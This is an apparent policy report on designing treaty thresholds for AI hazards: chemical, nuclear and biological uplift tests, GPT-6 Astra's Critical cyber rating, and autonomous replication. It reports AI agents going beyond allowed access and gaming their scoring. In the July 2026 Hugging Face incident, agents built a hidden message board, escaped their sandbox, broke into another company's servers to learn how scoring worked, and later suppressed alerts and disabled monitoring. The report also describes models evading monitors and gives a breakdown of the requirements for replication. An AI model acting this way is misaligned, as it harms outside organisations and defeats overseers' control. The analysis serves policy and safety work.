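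Public bodies can run such trials. The British institute commissioned one on hacking from the research organisation RAND, which tested 157 people between September 2025 and January 2026 (RAND, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*). An international reviewer could manage without its own laboratory by paying two institutes in different countries to keep staff, facilities and a list of volunteers ready, so that the eight weeks of work could begin when a developer submitted a model.

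### Chemical weapons

Researchers have studied chemistry much less than biology. Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.5 has about twelve pages on biology and no more than one on chemical, nuclear and radiological risks combined. None of the randomised trials described above tested chemistry. The British institute has found that models caught up with chemists on written questions more recently than with biologists, but these questions test knowledge, not what a novice could make.

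A poison gas also doesn't spread from person to person. Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing more than a dozen people and injuring thousands. If the treaty set the level for review at 50 victims, a similar attack abroad would be serious enough for an international reviewer to examine, but it would not reach 1,000 deaths, the suggested level for a refusal. To let the reviewer stop a model that helps with such attacks, negotiators would have to count serious injuries or accept a lower number of deaths.

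The main advantage of chemistry is that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already exists. It has chemists and procedures for handling confidential information, and nearly every state has joined its treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention. It could choose harmless compounds that are about as hard to make as the chemicals listed in the convention's schedules, and certify making them as proxy tasks. The convention also forbids its members to help anyone, in any way, to make chemical weapons. It is debatable whether a government that knowingly approved a model able to give such help would be breaking this rule, but the possibility gives states a reason to cooperate that they lack for most other AI hazards.

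However, the organisation shouldn't decide whether to approve models. Its expertise is in chemicals rather than software, and its decisions are already caught up in disputes between Russia and Western governments. It would be safer if the organisation advised on the test and the reviewer ran it.

### Who would hold the test questions

Testers have to keep some questions secret even in biology. Zhang and colleagues found that a few participants had tracked down questions from two public test sets online, and they ended data collection early for one of the sets. The British institute withholds the details of its high-risk tests to prevent misuse.

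Proxy tasks ease the problem because the danger lies in how people could use the skill rather than in the task itself. Hong and colleagues could therefore publish their design and success criteria for scientists in any country to criticise. Several institutes could each hold a share of the more sensitive written questions and give the reviewer only the scores, so a leak at one institute would spoil only part of the test.

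Nuclear weapons are different because the most informative test questions are themselves state secrets, which is partly why OpenAI studies the risk without setting a threshold. A question about why a particular design fails reveals which problem the designers had to solve, and a correct answer from the model would be secret too. The nuclear non-proliferation treaty bars its nuclear-armed parties from helping others acquire such weapons, so they could not lawfully give a realistic test to an international staff drawn from every member.

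A nuclear-armed state could get round this by testing the model in its own weapons laboratory and reporting only the verdict. If the model were American, other governments would then be relying on the United States to judge an American company. Russia or China could repeat the test, but the developer would have to give a rival state's weapons laboratory a copy of the model, probably without safeguards.

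A sealed computer might satisfy both sides. The developer would load the model onto a machine with no outside connection, and each state's testers would question it in private, announce a score, and then destroy the machine's memory under observation. That way, the developer would never see the questions and the testers would not keep the model. But a government could still lie about the score, and the others could not check it.

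An international reviewer therefore probably can't test for nuclear uplift in a way that would justify a refusal. It could require the approving state to certify that it had run a classified test, and member states could treat a missing certificate as a reason to withhold approval. For now, the difficulty of obtaining fissile material offers better protection. A group that had learned everything about bomb design from a model would still need enriched uranium or plutonium, which International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors already track in many countries. There is no comparable bottleneck for most viruses.

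### Specialised biological models

The trials tested general-purpose models, but some of the most relevant tools are much smaller and need far less computing power. Biological design models learn from proteins or genetic sequences instead of ordinary text, and scientists use them to propose new proteins for medicines. ESM3, a protein model that the American company EvolutionaryScale announced in 2024, took about 10²⁴ FLOP to train. That is a tenth of the European compute threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one, so the reviewer would not receive such a model under a treaty that used either threshold.

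President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI dealt with this by setting a separate threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A treaty could revive the idea, but universities build many of these models, and most of the models have nothing to do with disease. A narrower rule would be better, such as one that covers any model trained on the genetic sequences of viruses that infect people, whatever the model's size.

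Until recently, using a biological design tool took considerable expertise, which limited the danger. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* explains that general-purpose agents can now do some of the design work, so people with less training can use the tools. Experts can also try many more designs. A frontier model might therefore look harmless when testers examine it alone, and the design tool might be too small to trigger a review, even if the two together give an attacker an ability that neither provides separately. The reviewer should test frontier models with the best freely available biological tools attached.

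Developers of biological models can leave dangerous data out of training. The UK AI Security Institute reported in October 2026 that this worked for protein models that anyone can download, but that further training might restore the missing ability. On the same day it published a study of whether coding agents can rebuild biological tools from limited published information. To the extent they can, restricting access to the original tool would only delay an attacker. A reviewer would then do more good by limiting access to the dangerous data, although much of it is already public.

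### Comparing a model with the past

Developers also compare their models with the tools of an earlier year, such as 2021 for OpenAI's biology threshold, and a trial can't fully recreate those conditions. Active Site blocked AI tools for its internet group, but four of the 76 participants in that group still reported using one occasionally. Participants in later trials will have learned some of their biology from chatbots, and more of the web pages they consult will be AI-written. Control groups will therefore do better, and the measured uplift will shrink even if the models are as dangerous as before.

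The alternative, comparing each model with the best one already public, also has a statistical problem. Suppose 5% of novices succeed without AI, 18% with the best public model and 20% with a new one. The new model's uplift is 15 percentage points over no AI but only 2 points over the best public model. Researchers would need about 6,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference, almost eighty times as many as Active Site had.

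The parties to a treaty could avoid both problems by measuring the starting point once and recording it in the technical annex. Active Site's first estimate is that about 7% of novices can complete its core tasks in eight weeks with only the internet. If the threshold were an uplift of 10 percentage points, a model would cross it when 17% of novices succeeded with its help, regardless of the trial year. Testers would still need to repeat the measurement without AI every few years. Better videos or easier laboratory kits could also raise the success rate, and developers should not be held responsible for that increase.

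## Cyberattacks: GPT-6 Astra and the first Critical rating

Testing a model's hacking ability requires no volunteers or laboratory. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its GPT-6 Astra model Critical for cyberattacks based on such tests. Critical is the highest level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and no OpenAI model had received it before. OpenAI released Astra two days after rating it.

### Four weeks from warning to release

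OpenAI gave its first warning on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The night before, after a few days of internal tests, it had concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent, including in training. It also planned to have government agencies and some AI safety organisations test the model.

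Some of Astra's training had already stopped for two weeks after other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face in July. On 1 September OpenAI announced that Astra had reached the Critical level, and that it had delayed parts of the model's development and release for several weeks to strengthen its safeguards. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. Ordinary users could ask Astra to check code for security problems but not to write tools for breaking in, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

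OpenAI applied two standards of proof here, and a treaty could use both. "Cannot rule out" is a reasonable standard for postponing a release, because a mistake delays the developer by only a few weeks. Refusing a release should require a positive finding, like the one OpenAI made in September.

### What makes a model Critical

The definition of the threshold depends on two technical terms. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and an exploit is a working way to use a flaw in an attack. A model is Critical if it meets either of these conditions:

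- It can find zero-days of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working exploits for them, without human help.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise a new strategy for attacking hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

A "hardened" system has added defences that make it difficult to break into. The first condition requires a model to succeed against many systems, and the second requires it to plan and complete an attack. A model that could find flaws in a hundred products but could not navigate a company's network might meet only the first.

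### How strong the evidence is

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 publicly known flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Google's Chrome browser. The model receives a description of each flaw and has five attempts to exploit it. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the score may be inflated because Astra had seen old flaws in training. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and succeeded only by remembering a different one.

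OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra took control of the software far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days. This result is better evidence than the perfect score, because Astra could not have memorised the answers.

OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a widely used browser and the core of an operating system. They supervised it for safety but could not suggest ideas. Astra broke out of the browser's protections after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this version lacked some of the usual defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to succeed against the official release. Its attack on the operating system took less than 12 hours.

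Outside testers were less certain about hardened targets. Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, set Astra 226 challenges on real software and devices. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI had described the browser and the operating system as hardened, so the two companies either tested targets of different strength or meant different things by the word.

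Irregular's results also show that experts' estimates of difficulty are a weak basis for a threshold. The company sorted its challenges by expected difficulty, yet Astra solved 39% of the "hard" ones and only 30% of the "medium" ones. A treaty would do better to name the defences a test system must have than to rely on a label such as "hardened".

The strongest outside evidence came three months after the release. On 1 December, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which reports tests on its hardest simulated network. The institute had not planted a way in, and it switched off the models' cyber safeguards. Astra and its successor got through in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. This supports the second condition, since the models had to find their own route. A simulation still leaves out much of what attackers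 face, and the British government bodies DSIT and NCSC warn in *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026) that such tests give only a limited understanding of real-world performance.

Together, these results justify treating Astra as Critical. They don't show that it fully met the definition, because OpenAI has never specified how many systems count as "many". An international reviewer that refused a model on this evidence could expect the developer to dispute the meaning of "many" first.

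### Safeguards and their numbers

OpenAI had to guard against people using Astra for attacks and against Astra attacking something without being asked. To limit misuse, the company trained the model to refuse harmful requests and added automated monitors that can block an answer. It also watches for suspicious accounts and reserves the most sensitive abilities for approved users.

In one test, Astra refused 91.5% of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent, ten of them would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts would not be independent, and the test measured only the model's own refusals, without the monitors.

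OpenAI also tested the safeguards as a whole. Its automated searches found new ways around them, which it then addressed. Four outside companies found none that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure. But OpenAI's searches could use the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, while the companies saw only which stage of the safeguards had blocked a request. An international reviewer should insist on the same access as the developer's testers.

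For the second danger, OpenAI relies on training and on a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and actions. In one test, Astra never tried to break into the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so 56% of the time. However, the UK AI Security Institute found that in simulations Astra tampered with other people's software without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The monitor runs alongside the model instead of checking each action first, so harm can occur before it steps in. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and sometimes evaded the internal monitors when testers told it to try.

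OpenAI's leaders judged all this sufficient. The full report on the safeguards remains private, partly because it could help attackers.

### What a treaty threshold would trigger

Under OpenAI's rules, the Critical rating required stronger safeguards, but the company could still release the model once it judged them sufficient. A treaty that copied the threshold without stating its consequences would leave members to argue about them after a model had crossed it.

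Automatic refusal would be simple to apply, but it would ignore safeguards. Two developers with equally capable models would both be refused, even if one had tested its safeguards for months and the other had none. Refusal would also give developers a reason to avoid finding out that a model had crossed the threshold. A full review would be better, with the reviewer deciding whether the risk that remains with the safeguards in place is acceptable.

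The reviewer would need a rule for that decision that applies to every developer. It could base the rule on the three catastrophes that OpenAI's safeguards are meant to prevent: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of industrial or other critical systems, and a break-in to the international financial system that costs billions of dollars. Two institutes might each get 500 hours to try to make the safeguarded model do a harmless version of the work needed to cause one of these catastrophes. If either succeeded, the developer would have to fix the weakness and submit the model again.

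No test of this kind could show that the safeguards would hold against millions of users, or against a state that could work on them for far more than 500 hours. As a condition of approval, the developer would therefore have to fix new weaknesses within a set time, perhaps 48 hours, and suspend the relevant abilities if it could not. The reviewer would also have to inspect the developer's protection against theft separately, because the monitors would not cover a stolen copy.

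A delay to give people time to repair their software would work well for browsers, because their makers can fix a flaw within days and most users soon have the new version. It would help less with a power station's control equipment, which may run for decades and can't easily be shut down for updates. The delay would do little good unless someone used it to look for flaws, and the best tool for that is the model itself.

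### Defenders need the same ability

A security team often has to show that a flaw is dangerous before anyone will prioritise fixing it. The most convincing way is to build an exploit, as an attacker would. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of exploit-building tasks with its normal safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue, a programme for vetted defenders. A reviewer that judged only the public version would miss most of what approved users could do, but refusing the model outright would also deny those users this capability.

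Strict safeguards also hinder legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were struggling with frequent refusals from several companies' models. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately intends.

On 5 November OpenAI released a second Critical model, GPT-6 Cyber, which it built from Astra for security work. The model turned 948 known Linux flaws into working exploits, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found 81 serious new flaws in the Firefox browser, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, soon began releasing fixes. These benefit all Firefox users, including those in countries without access to the model.

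Software that only one country uses is different, because somebody with access to the model has to examine it. Shao (2026) reported in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* that only a small number of approved customers would get GPT-6 Cyber at first. By June OpenAI had cyber partnerships with seven governments and with EU institutions, according to Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026). All seven countries were wealthy or fairly wealthy: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea. The company also restricts access in places it considers high-risk. If a small state runs its water supply with locally written software, an attacker with a similar model could look for flaws in it while the state's own engineers might still be waiting for approval from an American company.

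An international reviewer could make fair access a condition of approval. Each member state might nominate a few institutions, such as its computer emergency team and its grid operator, and the developer would have to give them access unless the reviewer agreed that one was a security risk. Some governments would nominate their spies, a danger the developer could limit by allowing each institution to test only systems it operates and by keeping records of its requests. But a national grid often runs on the same products as its neighbours' grids, so even honest tests would find flaws that a spy could use abroad. Requiring institutions to report every new flaw to the product's maker within a few days would reduce the temptation to exploit it, but would not remove that temptation.

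### What "critical infrastructure" leaves undefined

A treaty could define the cyber hazard as "attacks on critical infrastructure", but states disagree about what that covers. An American presidential memorandum of 2024 lists 16 critical sectors, including commercial facilities such as stadiums and casinos. The European Union's 2022 directive on critical entities lists 11 sectors and does not include casinos, so an attack on a casino could count in the United States but not in the EU. China's 2021 regulation names several sectors but leaves it to the authorities in each to identify the particular systems.

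The lists also change. The United States added election systems in 2017, and Britain added data centres in 2024. If the treaty relied on national lists, any member could enlarge the reviewer's mandate by adding a sector to its list.

The drafters could avoid this by naming a few services and counting how many people lose each one and for how long. One million person-days without electricity, for example, could mean a million people for one day or 100,000 people for ten. Each service would need its own figure, because a day without emergency care can kill, while a day without card payments is a nuisance for most people. As with deaths, only losses outside the approving state should count.

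Testing for such attacks is harder than defining them. The public benchmarks that OpenAI used for Astra mostly cover browsers, operating systems and other general software. The largest, ExploitGym, has 869 challenges, all of which target ordinary programs, V8 (Chrome's JavaScript engine) or the Linux kernel. None targets the equipment that opens valves or switches power lines, even though OpenAI says disrupting such equipment is one of the catastrophes it is guarding against.

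The British institute has a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower. No model had completed it by early May 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Tech Jack Solutions' *UK AISI Appraisal Finds Frontier AI Exceeds Autonomous Cybersecurity Benchmarks* reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos did so within weeks. One simulation can't represent every factory and power station, and breaking into a control system doesn't by itself cause a disaster. To destroy a turbine, an attacker would also have to know how it fails and get past safety devices that may not be connected to any computer.

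A more basic difficulty is that models find flaws in products, and the same product can run in a hospital or a bakery. One of the zero-days Astra found during Irregular's tests was in a widely used database system. A tester can establish that the model can break into that system, but not whose database an attacker would choose. Infrastructure therefore belongs in the severity threshold, where it describes the harm. The capability threshold should describe the kinds of defence a model can overcome, regardless of who owns the system.

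### HAWK, an attack without a target

Some of the most serious cyber discoveries are weaknesses in cryptography, which can be found without breaking into anything. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) reports that the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, working with one researcher, found an attack on HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. Computers use digital signatures to check that a message or software update comes from the right sender. HAWK was designed to withstand future quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

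The attack effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, measured in bits. Each extra bit doubles an attacker's work, so cutting a key's strength from 128 bits to 64 reduces the work from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. This makes a previously infeasible attack possible for an organisation with enough computers.

Nobody was using HAWK yet, and PostQuantum.com reported in September 2026 that its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement. The discovery benefited the public. If it had come ten years later, with HAWK protecting software updates worldwide, someone who kept it secret might have been able to forge those updates. Every country that used the standard would have been exposed at once, even without an attack on any infrastructure.

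An entry limited to critical infrastructure would not cover this hazard. OpenAI's Critical threshold might not cover it either, because a mathematical weakness in a standard is neither an exploit for a particular system nor a complete attack. A treaty should name the hazard separately, for instance as the ability to find a practical attack on a widely used cryptographic standard.

This entry would be unusually easy to test in public. Cryptographers already publish weakened versions of their systems as challenges, and an institute could measure how strong a version a model can break. The tests would reveal no secrets, and any government could repeat them. The reviewer's response to a model that succeeds is harder to decide. A delay, with a duty to tell the standard's designers and the member states in confidence, would be more useful than a refusal. Refusing the model would not restore the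 broken standard, and other developers' models might soon find the same weakness. But replacing a standard can take many years, much longer than any delay a developer would accept, and some of the governments warned would be tempted to exploit the weakness.

### The outages of November 2026

In less than a week in mid-November 2026, Microsoft's email service failed worldwide, a network fault halted departures at every American airport, a software bug at JPMorgan Chase delayed banking, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. The Straits Times' *As string of tech outages raises alarm, Trump says everything is ‘fine’* (2026) noted that the flight halt was the longest in the United States since the attacks of September 2001. Many people online suspected a cyberattack.

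The government saw "zero" indication that the outages were connected or that attackers had caused them, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Microsoft said that AI was not the source of its outage. A contractor had been installing a new router at one of the two sites that the aviation agency linked to the airport problems.

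AI may still have contributed indirectly. Models are finding flaws so quickly that organisations are rushing to install patches, and a rushed patch can break something else. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of patching. McMillan (2026), in *What’s Behind the String of Tech Outages Disrupting Business and Travel*, adds that the large number of updates makes it harder to distinguish threats from the fixes for them.

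These events are a problem for any mandate that identifies a hazard by the damage done. More than 450 million people use the Microsoft services that failed, so under a treaty that classed email as an essential service, the failure would have counted as hundreds of millions of lost person-days, even though no one had attacked anything. If the treaty covered all damage to which a model contributed, reviewers could also attribute the damage from a failed repair to the model that found the original flaw. Developers would then have a reason to stop helping defenders or to avoid disclosing the flaws their models found.

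The treaty should therefore count damage from unauthorised access or deliberate disruption, and exclude damage from good-faith repairs. The reviewer could address hurried patching separately by asking developers to agree with software makers on how fast to report flaws. A maker that receives 20 reports a week can test each repair more carefully than one that receives 1,000 on the same day. Slower reporting would leave some flaws unpatched for longer, so developers should still report the most dangerous ones first.

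Even with a good definition, someone has to establish what happened. The United States had a Cyber Safety Review Board for this purpose, but *Major Outages Mount as Trump-Emptied Cyber Board Sits Vacant* (Hanson, 2026) reports that it has had no members since January 2025. Microsoft wrote the account of its own failure, and the aviation agency is investigating its failure with the contractor. Their explanations may well be correct, but a foreign government that had lost a day's air traffic would have little other evidence to check them against.

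An international reviewer can approve or refuse a model without solving this, because at that stage it is judging what the model could do. It would need an answer if, after an attack, a member state demanded that it withdraw an approval. Proof that a particular model was responsible may be in the developer's records, but if the attacker ran the model on their own computers, there might be no proof. The treaty could require developers to keep records of high-risk cyber work for a year and open them to independent investigators after a serious incident. If the investigators could not identify the model, the reviewer could still repeat its tests on the approved models capable of the attack and suspend any whose safeguards no longer held.

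## Autonomous replication and loss of control: the July 2026 Hugging Face break-in

Suspending a model's approval works only if the developer can switch the model off. A model that had copied itself to other people's computers would keep running whatever the reviewer decided. Researchers call this kind of copying autonomous replication, and it is the clearest route to an irreversible loss of control. But developers can also lose control of a model that stays on their own computers. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems while running on OpenAI's machines, and OpenAI took more than a week to notice.

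### What a model needs to replicate

A model would need four things to replicate by itself:

- **Computing power.** A frontier model needs a server with several specialised chips, which it would have to rent or hijack.
- **A copy of itself.** The model consists of its weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Developers guard the weights of their best models, but anyone can download those of an openly published one.
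- **A way to stay running.** The copy would have to restart after a crash and move elsewhere before a server's owner shut it down.
- **Money.** It would have to pay its bills, unless it used stolen computers.

Money may limit replication more than it seems. Suppose a copy needs eight chips that rent for $3 an hour each, or about $17,500 a month. If it earned $20,000 a month from fraud or freelance programming, it would take seven months to save the first month's rent for a second copy. A model that could hijack servers wouldn't have to pay rent, so skill at hacking makes replication much easier.

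An agent can also copy just the program that directs it, which then keeps sending requests to the model on the developer's servers. The developer could stop any number of these copies by blocking the account they use. A treaty should count only copies that run where the developer can't switch them off.

### Testing for replication

Britain's AI Security Institute tests these abilities separately. RepliBench, which it published in April 2025, has 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks include renting a server and stealing a model file from a simulated company. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the first five models tested, succeeded more than half the time in 15 of the groups when it had ten attempts at each task. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it did so in only 9 groups. Models struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

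By the end of 2025, the institute reported that two newer models had success rates above 60% on its replication tests, compared with about 5% for models from 2023. It still thought a real attempt at replication was unlikely to succeed, and had not seen a model make one unprompted. These results are a poor guide to GPT-6 Astra, which is much better at hacking than any 2025 model.

A model that scores well on each part may still fail at the whole. If it had a 60% chance of completing each of the four parts, and the chances were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. But when agents share their discoveries, each part needs only one agent to solve it.

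A closed test also leaves out the people who would get in the model's way. A real cloud company might notice an unpaid bill or strange traffic, and a real bank might freeze the account. Testers could learn more by giving the model internet access, but that is itself dangerous. The British institute used to allow this in its hacking tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the company's Mythos 5 model went beyond the test in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. The institute no longer provides internet access as standard in these tests.

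### How the agents reached Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, where an agent must exploit a particular flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer without internet access, but all the agents could install software from one shared service.

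On 12 May, two months before the attack, an agent in a training run left a note on this service asking other agents for a missing file, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The service gradually became a message board, and by 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through it. OpenAI acknowledges in its technical report that its security staff investigated an alert on 27 June and saw that agents were using the service to communicate, but advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents used the service so heavily that it went down on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July.

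The agents had a new message board by the next day. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with the research organisation Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files through the board in under a week. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and cooperative and never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

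On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that had leaked online. Over the next three days agents used the credentials and previously unknown flaws to run commands on 41 of the company's servers and download four private collections of code. Hugging Face said the agents also accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

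OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. An alarm at OpenAI went off on 19 July, the day agents took control of part of its research network. On 20 July, staff connected this incident to the Hugging Face break-in.

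### Why they did it

The agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face to cheat on the test. Many had impossible tasks, which required them to exploit a flaw that nobody could exploit. Within hours they worked out how to generate the hidden text without exploiting anything, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. METR concluded that they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

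OpenAI puts more weight on the explanation that agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. METR's explanation fits better with the fact that many agents already had the answer and thought their task was impossible. But METR had to rely on AI agents to read most of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, and found that these readers made mistakes. OpenAI's scoring program never made the check the agents under study were worried about, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

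The agents generally recognised that the attack was out of bounds. Even so, of the 533 that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the first agent treated as authorisation. A few refused to take part, and some tried to stop others from transferring private data.

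### Shutdowns, hearings and a lawsuit

OpenAI stopped the tests, locked away the experimental model and paused some training. It called the incident a "warning shot". *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026), given on 30 September, describes similar behaviour across the industry.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its attorney general called the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The state wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties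 would total only $400,000, so an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more.

OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI company has identified, according to the Associated Press's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) partly supports this claim. It describes four cases in which Anthropic's models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but someone had connected the tests to the internet by mistake. It took a search of 481 million transcripts to establish that there were no other cases as serious, which suggests that a developer can easily miss one.

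### Was it replication, a cyberattack or loss of control?

The agents did only some of what replication requires:

| Part of replication | What happened in July |
|---|---|
| Getting computing power | Agents ran commands on Hugging Face's servers and on a cloud customer's hijacked application |
| Copying the model | OpenAI's account describes no copying of the weights |
| Staying running | Agents left programs running on Hugging Face's servers, but the agents themselves stopped when OpenAI's test runs ended |
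| Paying for it | OpenAI paid for the computers that ran the models |

A treaty entry limited to replication would therefore not have covered the attack. Nor would it have covered what happened on 19 July, when agents running on a different experimental model found keys and code that earlier agents had left on the shared service and used them to regain administrator access. Switching off the earlier agents hadn't ended the danger, even though no model had copied itself.

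The incident was plainly a cyberattack, but whether it was also a loss of control depends on the definition. For more than a week nobody at OpenAI was directing or correcting the agents, yet the company could stop them once it understood what was happening. The Global Compact on Extreme AI Risks covers only "irreversible" loss of control, so it would exclude the incident. OpenAI's loss-of-control tiers wouldn't settle the question, because they are based on how well a model evades monitors, and OpenAI wasn't monitoring the agents' reasoning in these tests.

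The known damage was well below every severity threshold discussed so far. Nobody died, and there is no sign of losses near $1 billion. A reviewer could still treat the attack as evidence of what the same agents might do to a hospital network, but it would have to argue that separately, because the exposure of five datasets isn't enough evidence that a model could kill 1,000 people.

### Whether to name replication in the treaty

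Replication is specific enough to test. An institute can check whether a model copied its weights to another computer and started them running, while two governments could argue for years about whether a model was "out of control". Replication also crosses borders easily, because a copy can rent a server in any country that sells computing power. Testers could use a small, harmless model as the file to be copied, and publish most of the results.

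However, the individual skills are ordinary ones that companies want in their agents, such as renting servers, moving large files and restarting failed programs. Most frontier models may therefore soon pass a test of these skills, and a threshold that every model crosses doesn't help a reviewer choose between them. Naming only replication would also encourage developers to guard their weights closely but neglect what agents can do while still running on the developer's own systems, which was the problem in July.

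A wider entry would be better if it included something outsiders could measure, such as how long a developer needs to stop every running copy of a model. The reviewer could hold unannounced drills and require the developer to stop them all within 24 hours. OpenAI might have failed such a drill. Its alarm went off on 19 July, and staff reported on 23 July that they had shut down the whole family of experimental models. They then found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

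The treaty could name replication within this entry as an automatic trigger for review. A model would go to the reviewer if it completed the whole sequence in a realistic test or if its developer had failed to stop it in time. To justify a refusal, the reviewer should also have to show that the model could do catastrophic harm once it was loose, for example because it had crossed the threshold for cyberattacks. This is because a copy of Astra that nobody can find could attack one target after another, while a copy of a mediocre chatbot would only be a nuisance.

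### Models that never leave the building

None of this would help if the reviewer examined models only before release. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the July attack, so it would never have submitted that model for review. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic also has an internal model, known as Model 2, that it doesn't plan to release.

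METR's *Frontier Risk Report* assessed the danger from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. In its June 2026 progress report, METR said that repeating such company-wide assessments periodically looked much more promising for misalignment than assessing a single model at its public release. OpenAI took part in the first assessment, but this didn't prevent the July attack. An assessment twice a year can find weak monitoring or careless procedures, but it can't catch a three-day attack.

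A treaty would need rules for the time between assessments. Developers could notify the reviewer when they begin a training run above the compute threshold, whether or not they plan to release the model. Before testing a model with its safeguards off, they could be required to show that the sandbox would contain it and that someone was monitoring the test. Without these precautions, a treaty that demanded more tests of dangerous abilities would create more opportunities for accidents like the one in July.

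OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face's systems. That is encouraging, but OpenAI made the estimate in hindsight, when it already knew what to look for. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI also reported in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. An inspector should therefore test the monitoring by trying to evade it, not just confirm that it exists.

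Governments will object more strongly to this kind of inspection than to tests of finished products, since inspectors would see research that rivals want to copy. METR's investigation shows one way to partly meet this objection. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI, where they read agents' private reasoning and interviewed staff. OpenAI removed some details of how it trained the model before they published. But OpenAI also chose the dates that the investigation covered, and the questions that it and METR agreed on did not include how well its safeguards worked or whether the agents would have done something worse. An international inspector would need the power to choose its questions without the developer's agreement, even if the developer could keep trade secrets out of the published answers.

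### Able to, or inclined to

The July attack depended on the agents' inclinations as well as their capabilities, and a capability threshold measures only capabilities. OpenAI later built a test of how often a model compromises infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses for ChatGPT. The model's underlying skill was the same in both setups, so a capability threshold would not have distinguished between them.

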